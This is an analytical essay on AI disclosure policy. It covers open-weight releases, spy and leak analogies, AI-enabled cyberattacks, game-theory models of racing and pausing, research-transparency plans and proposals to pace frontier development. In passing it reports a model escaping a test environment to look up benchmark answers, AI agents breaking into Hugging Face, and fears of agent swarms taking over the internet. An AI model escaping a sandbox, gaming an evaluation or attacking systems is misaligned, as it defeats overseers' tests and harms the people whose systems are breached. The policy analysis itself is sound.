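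The Soviet Union translated the Smyth Report, the official 1945 American account of the atomic bomb project, and printed about 30,000 copies. Soviet spies had already supplied much of the same information to a handful of people, but the book made it available to thousands of engineers. One of the American cuts also backfired. An early printing included the fact that the by-products of fission could "poison" a reactor and stop it, and a later edition left this out. The Russian translation included it, so someone had evidently compared the two editions and noticed what the Americans wanted to hide.

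The bombing of Hiroshima probably did more to speed up the Soviet project than the Smyth Report did. Stalin had known about the American work for years, and his spies had told him how to build a bomb, but he gave his own project only modest resources until Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, he put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of a committee with power to take whatever it needed. The end of the war in Europe had also freed people and money, so the demonstration wasn't the only reason for the change, but it is a strong example of the first kind of help.

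### How far the comparison holds

Missing papers reveal less in AI than they did in physics. Flyorov could learn something from them because physicists normally published nearly everything. AI companies withhold a lot of ordinary commercial research, so a missing paper may mean only that a method is worth money. Rivals also don't need missing papers to infer that American companies are trying to build more powerful AI. Everyone knows that already, but not how close the companies are.

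Secrets about AI methods are probably harder to keep than those of the Manhattan Project, which could hold its scientists at guarded sites for the length of the war. AI researchers change jobs, talk to friends at other companies and work on products that competitors can buy. The rumour about the Euler equations reached OpenAI before the mathematicians published anything. A company can reasonably hope to protect a few valuable details, but it can't count on hiding the general direction of its research for long.

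Even with American designs, the Soviet Union needed years to find uranium and build the reactors and chemical plants required for a bomb. The comparison with China holds fairly well in this respect, because Chinese AI companies are short of chips and a published method doesn't let them catch up at once. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have plenty of chips, so a good idea from one of them is much more useful to the other two than to a Chinese company.

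Espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two on its atomic bomb project, which took about seven years. The American lead in AI is probably only three to nine months, so a disclosure that saved a Chinese company even two months would remove a large part of it. But many AI methods become known within months anyway, which limits how much time a company can gain by withholding them.

Theft is a bigger danger in AI than it was in the 1940s. Klaus Fuchs could steal a design for the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium and build the bomb. A spy who copies a model's weights has stolen a finished model, and whoever receives it needs only enough chips to run it.

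## Releasing model weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. People can then run the model without the developer's knowledge, study it, and retrain it for other purposes. They need many chips to do this with a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot charges customers $3 per million tokens to run K3 for them, and CFR notes that some versions of the leading American models cost less.

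Publishing the weights also takes away most of the developer's means of preventing misuse. A company that sells access to a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter what customers send, watch for suspicious behaviour and close accounts. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and a user can weaken them by training the model further on examples in which it complies. McGuire says they are relatively easy to remove.

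A developer can't undo the release either. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 worldwide in June because it ran the model itself. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot had published the weights on 27 July, so it could offer a better-behaved successor but couldn't fix the copies people already had. A developer that is unsure about a risk can still publish later if it waits.

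### What outsiders can learn from weights

With a model's weights, researchers can examine it much more thoroughly than they can through a chat window. They can run it as often as they like, without the company's filters, and the developer can't change it between tests. They can record the numbers the model computes as it runs and search them for signs that it detects that it is being tested. They can also retrain it to check for abilities it didn't show at first. None of this requires the developer's permission, so CAISI and METR have both been able to test Chinese models without the developers' involvement.

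Weights reveal much less about how the developer made the model. The Decoder reports that Moonshot also published a technical report for K3 and some of its software for running models and AI agents. But Moonshot only described how it had collected the training data and didn't release the data, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out, so nobody outside the company can repeat the training. The weights also can't prove or disprove the White House's allegation that Moonshot used Claude's answers and banned chips.

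Outsiders also can't tell from a model's weights whether its maker has a stronger one. Before it released K3.1 Pro, Moonshot trained a version that was better at hacking and kept it internal, which the public knows only because the company disclosed it.

Legal terms also limit some open releases. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that K3's weights came with a restrictive licence. A licence may affect whether a bank or a cloud company uses the weights, but it won't deter criminals.

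### The letter and Anthropic's reply

K3 alarmed US officials enough that they considered banning Chinese models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to oppose a ban, Fortune (2026) reported. He shared an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI signed late. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

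The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibiting release, because defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use. They also deny that closed models are safer by default, because hackers can break into them and they can fail in ways "that outsiders cannot detect". If everyone depends on a few closed models, one failure affects many people. The letter compares open models to open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve.

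The comparison with open-source software is only partly sound. A programmer who finds a flaw in the code can correct it and send out an update, which most users will want to install. Researchers can't yet read a model's weights the way programmers read code, and people who want to misuse a model have no reason to switch to a safer version.

Amodei replied three days later in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who mostly operate outside legitimate American businesses. It also wouldn't address his greatest fear, an authoritarian government with better AI than the United States. The most dangerous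 model, he argued, might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

He repeated his calls for chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and asked for mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He admitted that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. He thought it might, since biological weapons threaten China too.

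The two texts have more in common than the public quarrel suggested. Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. The signatories accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models, though they defend distillation as a normal technique. They and Amodei disagree mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei worries most about biology, where he thinks a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while protecting a population against it would take years. He doesn't claim to have proved this and says tests should decide it.

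Compulsory tests would probably be harder on open models than Amodei's neutral wording implies. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous in biology, its maker can add a filter and sell it anyway, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The maker of an open model can't rely on a filter. A sensible test would therefore measure what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. If the model failed, the developer would have to keep it closed or take the ability out of the weights. Such a rule could keep the most capable open models off the market without anybody calling it a ban. That may be justified, but the signatories have reason to see it as a restriction on open weights. (Amodei does mention research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open weights safer.)

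Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Hugging Face distributes the models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. One critic quoted by The Next Web said Anthropic was absent because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy".

### Zuckerberg's case for wide access

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a more political argument in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 July, writing that the defining question about superintelligence was "who will have access to it". The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that he wanted individuals to have it, with a balance of power as one of his principles. Two weeks later he argued in a 14-page letter that wide distribution protects people against concentrated power, as summarised in Fox Business's *Zuckerberg lays out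 vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

Kokotajlo also fears concentrated power, but he wants outsiders to have monitored access while the weights stay secure. Zuckerberg's argument likewise supports access more clearly than it supports open weights, and Meta itself distinguishes between the two. On the day of the long letter, Meta announced an open model, Muse Glimmer, that can run on a personal computer. It promised developers only access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, Fortune (2026) reported. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had written that Meta might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, Nolan (2025) reported.

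People who care about the balance of power have a reason to prefer released weights to access through a company's service, since a company or government can cut off that access overnight. But if companies release small models and keep their best ones private, the independence that weights give the public becomes less valuable as the gap between those models grows.

### Openness as a way to lead

The July letter's signatories also think American leadership depends on how widely an open ecosystem spreads through the economy, and that no single frontier model can decide it. On this view, companies around the world build on the models they can download, so the country that supplies those models gains influence over the products, standards and skills that develop around them.

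China is the best example so far. The USCC, the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, has since studied the Chinese approach. Its *Two Loops* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which more people adopt a model, their use leads to improvements, and the improvements attract more people. By then, developers had made over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, more than for any other family. These aren't all successful products, since anyone can upload a slightly altered model. In a video on Chinese AI, Brookings says Chinese models are attractive because they offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost.

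*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), published in September by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to China's cheaper open-weight models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) concludes that American rules penalising open weights would give other countries the lead in open models.

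This is leadership in adoption, which a country can have while its best model is months behind. Chinese companies have reasons to seek it that don't apply to the leading American companies. Tech Policy Press notes that the chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve many users while training their next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips. Open releases also bring young companies attention from investors and researchers. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) also cites national prestige and the chance to undermine American laboratories' income as reasons. Chinese chipmakers get a model to design for, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

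Most of these are good reasons for a company that is behind and short of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more chips and plenty of paying customers, whose money helps fund the next model. They would lose much more by giving their best models away. China's success therefore doesn't show that the leading company should release its weights, though it is a decent argument for a trailing American company, such as Meta, to do so.

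It is also unclear how much power a country gains when foreigners download its models. British and Japanese users lost Fable 5 in June because the American government objected to it, but a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. This makes Chinese open models attractive to foreign users, but it also leaves Beijing with little leverage over them beyond withholding the next version.

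### Attackers with open models

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The attackers use programs, originally built to test an organisation's own defences, that let AI agents search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

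The NCSC attributes the low cost of such attacks largely to the wide availability of these programs, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to models that run on a company's servers. This is good evidence that open models help real attackers, but the agency doesn't estimate how many attackers use open models and how many use resellers. If open models disappeared, some attackers would switch to resellers. A company can at least close a reseller's accounts when it finds them, but it can't cut off access to a model that attackers have already downloaded.

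The dates don't distinguish between the possible causes of the rise either. Moonshot published K3's weights about five weeks before September, so they could have contributed, but other open models were already available. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, too late to have started the rise.

So far the attacks exploit old weaknesses, and defenders can detect the agents, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be harder to spot. It says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. That is more reassuring for a well-run bank than for a small charity with no security staff.

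David Chismon, who co-wrote the report, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on. The NCSC had already written in September, in *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. This is probably because an attacker loses little when an agent breaks something, whereas a hospital can't let an agent experiment on its own network. This difference counts against the letter's assumption that equally capable models give neither side an advantage.

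### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit misuse by changing K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports the company's account that the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to material about security in the training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Maier says nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which is a little hard to reconcile with the security tasks.

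It then compared two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to run arbitrary code on the target. Within three attempts, the version with all the training data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%. K3 had succeeded on 33.3%.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away only 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points the model had gained since K3, or about a sixth. Most of the hacking skill apparently comes with being good at programming, which a company can't remove without ruining its product. Removing dangerous knowledge might work better in biology, where fewer ordinary tasks depend on it, but Moonshot's experiment doesn't test that.

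Moonshot's scores aren't comparable with those from the British and American government tests. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 browser flaws in UK AISI / CAISI's assessment, but it did on a third of Moonshot's tasks, so Moonshot's test is probably easier. Outsiders can now run their own tests on the released version, but they can't check how much the removal achieved because they don't have the unreleased version.

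One company's restraint also does little if a competitor publishes something more dangerous. Moonshot itself reported that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so a criminal looking for a free hacking model could have downloaded that one.

Moonshot also said it doesn't want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, a principle that could matter more than the removal. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open developer followed this principle, defenders would have better tools for a while before each open model's release, much as Project Glasswing's partners did, though they would still have to use that time to repair their software. The principle also depends on honest comparisons with closed models, and Moonshot based this one on its own internal test.

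### Defenders with open models

The best-known defensive use of an open model followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Staff had to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, SC Media reported. They first tried closed models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but these refused much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The passwords and other credentials in the records never left the company.

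In a passage quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face complained after a break-in that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", while safeguards blocked its own investigation. The attacker was running on closed OpenAI models, some of them unreleased, and OpenAI's decision to keep their weights private did not protect Hugging Face.

Hugging Face drew the sensible lesson that defenders should have a capable model they can run themselves, though it had an interest in drawing it, since its business is hosting open models and it signed the July letter. American companies could deal with the refusals by vetting defenders in advance, and some already do. But an organisation that discovers an intruder at the weekend may not have been vetted, and may not want to send stolen passwords to another company in any case.

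The case is a weaker argument for open weights at the frontier. GLM-5.2 was good enough for reading logs even though it was months behind the best closed models. Mozilla has had the largest success so far in the harder work of finding unknown flaws, mostly using the closed Claude Mythos Preview. Defenders seem to get much of what they need from open models that are several months behind.

### Whether China will keep its models open

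China may not keep releasing its best weights. The day after K3 came out, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, he called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI secure, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). By August, Cheung and Wang saw Beijing moving towards a tiered system in which companies would release basic models freely and submit frontier models to a security review, while the most sensitive ones would be available only inside China.

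Some of the best Chinese models are closed. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing its weights. Alibaba says the model rivals the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. It didn't publish the weights of its earlier Max models either, although developers have adapted its open models more than any others. But Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so Chinese companies as a whole haven't stopped releasing weights.

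If more Chinese companies follow Alibaba, the letter's signatories will lose one of their arguments, that the United States must match a rival that gives its best models away. But American companies would find it easier to lead in open models, because the competition would be weaker.

If Beijing kept the strongest Chinese models inside the country, Anthropic would have less reason to worry about criminals using frontier Chinese weights, though the models already published would remain available. It would be harder to assess Anthropic's greater worry, that an authoritarian state might hold a powerful model in secret. American and British testers have learned most of what they know about the safety of Chinese models from weights they could download or services they could use. Without that access, foreign governments would have to rely on spies and guesswork to judge how far behind China is.

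## Opening research to rivals so that both can slow down

A developer's disclosures can help its rivals slow down as well as speed up. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and work out when two developers will stop because each can see that the other has stopped.

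Armstrong and colleagues assumed that developers choose their precautions once, and found that knowing more about each other usually makes a race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers watch each other and respond. They could also stand for the United States and China. Both improve their technology at the same steady speed until they stop, and neither can restart after stopping. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The more advanced technology also creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both developers' profits. The risk comes only from developing the technology, so it disappears once both have stopped, while the profits continue.

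### How far two visible rivals go

A little more progress raises a developer's profits by some percentage, but also brings some chance of a disaster that wipes them all out. The developer stops when the rate of profit growth no longer exceeds the hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time.

The following made-up numbers fit the paper's formulas. Two developers divide a fixed amount of profit. One at level *a*, with a rival at level *b*, gets the share

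e<sup>0.2*a*</sup> / (e<sup>0.2*a*</sup> + e<sup>0.2*b*</sup>).

The hazard is 0.02 times the higher of the two levels.

When the two developers are tied, each gets half the profits. Moving one level ahead raises a developer's share to 55%, so its profits grow by about 10% per level. The hazard reaches the same rate at level 5 (0.02 × 5 = 0.1), and neither developer goes past that level if they can see each other. A developer that stops there knows that its rival will notice at once and will have no reason to go on alone.

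The lower limit is about level 3.4, where a developer would stop if its rival had stayed at level 0. It would then have two-thirds of the profits, and further progress would raise them at a rate of 6.7%, equal to the hazard at that level. In every equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither side would want to change alone), the more advanced technology therefore ends up between about 3.4 and 5.

Both developers would have done better to stop at the start, when each would have had half the profits at no risk. If they both stop at level 5, each still gets half, but only after running a 22% risk of disaster. They can't just stop at level 2, because if one did, the other would go on to about level 4 and take 60% of the profits. In this model, visibility does lead both to stop, but only a binding agreement would make them stop early.

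The limits depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Where the frontier stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.4 to 5 | 11% to 22% |
| Profits twice as sensitive to a lead (0.4 instead of 0.2) | 3.7 to 10 | 13% to 63% |
| Hazard twice as high (0.04 instead of 0.02) | 2 to 2.5 | 8% to 12% |

The last row shows why it can help to share evidence of danger with a rival. If the hazard is 0.04 times the level but both developers believe it is 0.02 times the level, they may go on to level 5, with a 39% chance of disaster. If both know the true hazard, they stop by level 2.5, and the chance is at most 12%.

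Developers in the model care only about their own profits, so they stop later than they would if they also cared about harm to everyone else. The model also assumes that a halt removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if a dangerous technology stays dangerous after everyone stops improving it, developers who already face a high risk have little left to lose and may race for longer.

### Slow news and low trust

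Outsiders usually can't see when a company stops training. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume in their model that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. During the delay, the developer that stopped falls behind, while the risk of disaster continues because its rival is still racing. If news travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes.

In one of the paper's examples, a continuing race would cause a disaster after one period on average, and racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than about 15 periods on average to arrive. Two developers who are sure of each other's good sense can apparently avoid an endless race even when news is very slow, at least when the danger is this great. If news arrives faster than that, both eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot. The overshoot gets smaller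 as news gets faster.

Fudenberg and Koh next address the harder problem of trust by allowing each developer to suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the rival sees. The race can then end in one of two ways: one developer stops first and hopes that the other follows, or both stop on an agreed date.

Faster news about a rival's work makes it safer to stop first, because a reasonable rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it more tempting to break an agreement to stop on the same date. A developer can keep going until it has checked that the other has really stopped, and faster news makes that check quicker. If both developers reason this way, neither stops.

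The same example shows how transparency can first hurt and then help. Suppose each developer thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop.

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | What happens between two reasonable developers |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 periods | They may stop on an agreed date, or race to disaster |
| 0.6 to 2.3 periods | They always race to disaster |
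| Less than 0.6 periods | Going first can pay, so they don't always race |

Even instant news guarantees only that two reasonable developers will race to disaster no more than about 30% of the time.

This result is a reason to be careful with half-measures, but in the example extra transparency does this kind of damage only in a narrow range, when developers put the chance of a reasonable rival between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, going first becomes worthwhile before the agreed stop breaks down. Below about 5%, no amount of transparency helps. Better inspections would not sway an American official who is certain that Beijing would never stop, or a Chinese official who is certain of the same about Washington. The percentages are low because the example makes racing almost suicidal, and developers facing a smaller danger would need more trust.

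Real companies can also slow down without stopping, and start again later. Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allows for this by letting developers keep pace with safety research. When the risk is moderate, they can sustain a slower pace only if rivals can see their internal progress within some maximum delay. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain it whatever the delay. But racing together is also an equilibrium, whatever the delay, so openness makes a slowdown possible but does not guarantee it.

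*Racing to Ruin* mentions related work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), who study how developers invest in safety when their capabilities differ and they lack full information about each other's. In that work, a developer is unsure how strong its rival is, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it is unsure whether its rival has stopped or ever would. This difference matters for disclosure because a developer may be able to show that it has stopped without showing how strong it is. For example, an inspector could confirm that a data centre was no longer training models without publishing any test scores or methods. An impressive mathematical result shows how capable a model is, but not whether its developer has slowed down.

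### What Plan A would make public

The AI Futures Project wants AI companies to open far more of their research than inspectors would need to see. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends that the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly. Each could then take its time over safety without worrying that the other was racing ahead. A METR employee who reviewed the plan on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes "total research transparency" as central to it. Under the plan, anyone could see almost anything an AI company's researchers can see, and run almost any experiment they can run.

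The plan would divide data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres would only run finished models for customers. Companies could train models and run experiments only in research data centres. The companies would still own these centres, but American and Chinese auditors would monitor them. Anyone could buy computing time there and study a model halfway through its training.

The public would have access to the algorithms, the code, the experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning. The weights would stay secret, along with some training data and settings, and even the company's own staff couldn't look at them directly. To make theft harder, the plan would limit the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second and put a copy of everything that leaves in a public database. At that speed, a thief would need about a month to copy a model the size of Kimi K3, assuming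 one byte per weight and no other traffic. The limit alone wouldn't stop a patient thief, but it would give other people time to notice.

The AI Futures Project compares this with three more restrictive options and guesses how much algorithmic progress would leak under each to outsiders, including secret projects.

| Option | What outsiders learn | Who can judge whether a system is safe | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
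|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except the weights and some data | Anyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved | Researchers and auditors at the site, and others as far as the reports allow | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Researchers and auditors who can't leave or send messages out | About 14% |
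| Shutdown | That large-scale AI research has stopped | Nobody needs to, since there are no new systems | None, since there is no new progress |

The project calls these guesses very rough and admits that it has no security expertise. Even the most open option doesn't leak everything, because some progress comes from large datasets that would stay inside. Filtered transparency would still leak a lot, because researchers would remember the methods when they went home. If the guesses are about right, filtering reduces the leak by less than a third while depriving outside scientists of much of the evidence. A much larger reduction would require researchers and auditors to live in isolation, and the rest of the world would have to trust them.

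### The benefits and the price

The AI Futures Project expects the main benefit to be better decisions. Officials who regulate AI depend on experts from the companies they regulate, since few others know the latest results. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could point out mistakes. Many more people could also do alignment research on the newest models.

The METR employee is enthusiastic about this part. METR currently has to justify each question in advance, which a friend compared to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. With total transparency, evaluators could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about.

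The second benefit is that power would be harder to abuse. A company or government that trained a model to be secretly loyal to it would leave a record that others could find. Courts and legislatures could also check whether a regulator was treating companies fairly.

The plan might also give companies less reason to race. A company may want to research systems that no longer reason in readable text, which would be harder to supervise, because it fears a competitor will do so first. (All four companies that took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report said they didn't use such designs.) Under Plan A, competitors would see the research and could copy the results, so the company would gain little by taking the risk.

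Fudenberg and Koh's model gives this argument some support, but it also shows a risk. Rivals that share their methods will be closer together, and in the model the upper limit of 5 comes from a tie, while a developer far ahead of its rival would stop sooner. Total transparency helps only if sharing also removes most of the profit from getting ahead. Sharing algorithms might do that, but companies would still compete for chips, data and customers. Plan A therefore needs its limits on training as well as its openness, because publishing every method without those limits would mostly help everyone go faster.

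The AI Futures Project admits that the leaks would help secret projects, and its main answer is to restrict the development of new methods. It also worries about "safety theatre", because a company that can't hide embarrassing results may avoid the experiments that would produce them. It expects opposition from the leading companies and much of the US government.

The METR employee agrees that the politics would be very difficult. Washington would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up most of the value of their intellectual property. The United States would also have to surrender "a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead against China", and Plan A's limits on computing power would probably reduce the lead further. The employee expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, and thinks it could achieve a lot. But the employee also believes that anything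 less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

This drawback may be decisive for someone who wants a lead to prevent conquest. It is less of an objection for someone who wants a lead only to gain time for safety work, since an agreement that slowed both countries would provide that time directly. The danger is that China breaks the agreement after the United States has shared its methods. The United States couldn't take them back, though it would still have more chips.

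### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Any agreement to slow down depends on verification, which lets each side check that its rival is complying instead of having to trust it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technologies could support AI agreements as they supported nuclear arms agreements.

But it isn't yet clear what inspectors should check. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) write that companies would first have to agree on what a slower pace means. They could limit the capability of new models, the use of computing power, or the share of resources used to build new systems instead of running existing ones. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says researchers don't yet know what is technically possible.

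Each of these limits would be hard to check. People worry most about capability, but tests can miss what a model can do. Inspectors can find large data centres fairly easily, but the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. Plan A's separation of inference and research data centres is sensible for this reason. Inspectors at an inference centre would only have to confirm that it was running approved models, which is simpler than interpreting everything a research team does. They would still have to find any undeclared data centres.

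Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees, are a more modest step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks, and commits Anthropic to letting them in. They could tell American competitors and officials whether a company was keeping its promises. Beijing would have much less reason to trust American evaluators who work inside American companies with the companies' permission. Verification between the two countries would need inspectors both accept, or devices both can examine.

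### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI company employees published a petition titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked only for the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted society to be able to slow down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Kaplan, who later released their companies' loss figures. By mid-September the petition had nearly 1,400 signatures, according to Leicht and Singer.

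A week after the petition appeared, several members of the AI Futures Project suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that the United States could start slowing down alone. They argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. They call their ideas tentative and say they spent less than a week on them. They are right, but only to the extent that China depends on copying, and it is unclear how much it does. A unilateral slowdown would probably reduce the American lead, though by less than the length of the slowdown.

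The debate drew much more attention in September. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, traces this to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. One of his posts had 172 million views. Four days later Amodei published his essay.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an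 extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which needn't happen in strict order. First, companies would accept embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He wrote that coordinated pacing could buy time without sacrificing the American lead, and he didn't want to halt training.

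That last claim is doubtful unless China slows down too, because the one to two years Amodei wants is longer than the current lead of perhaps three to nine months. Tighter chip controls could make up some of the difference, but the rest would have to come from an agreement with Beijing or slower copying.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites other critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in front. A slowdown could suit a leading company by giving it more time to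 sell its current models. Outside evaluators and public rules would make it harder for the company to exploit a slowdown in this way.

Critics also attacked what Amodei wrote about China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. According to Bauschard, Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, or why it would matter more than factories, energy and alliances. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it.

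### Beijing, Washington and the second essay

The Chinese government rejected the idea within days. Its foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". The rejection is unsurprising, since Amodei wants China to slow down while it is behind and while Washington still restricts its access to chips. Singer thinks China's position may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

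The US government wasn't enthusiastic either. Leicht said in September that President Trump had indicated he wasn't interested in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Some people also argued that the president could use antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, to stop companies from coordinating. Companies that want to slow down together therefore need the government's help.

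The White House took a small step during Xi Jinping's state visit in September, when it moved to establish a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could help contain an accident, and regular use might build some trust. But neither government would learn from it whether the other had slowed down, which is the information that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

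Amodei published this second essay on 30 November. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He also admits that a leading company, though it has more influence over others' safety practices, speeds up the whole field.

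Most of the essay is about American law. Amodei wants legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of frontier development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has committed itself to waiting only 14 days. It is also delaying pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

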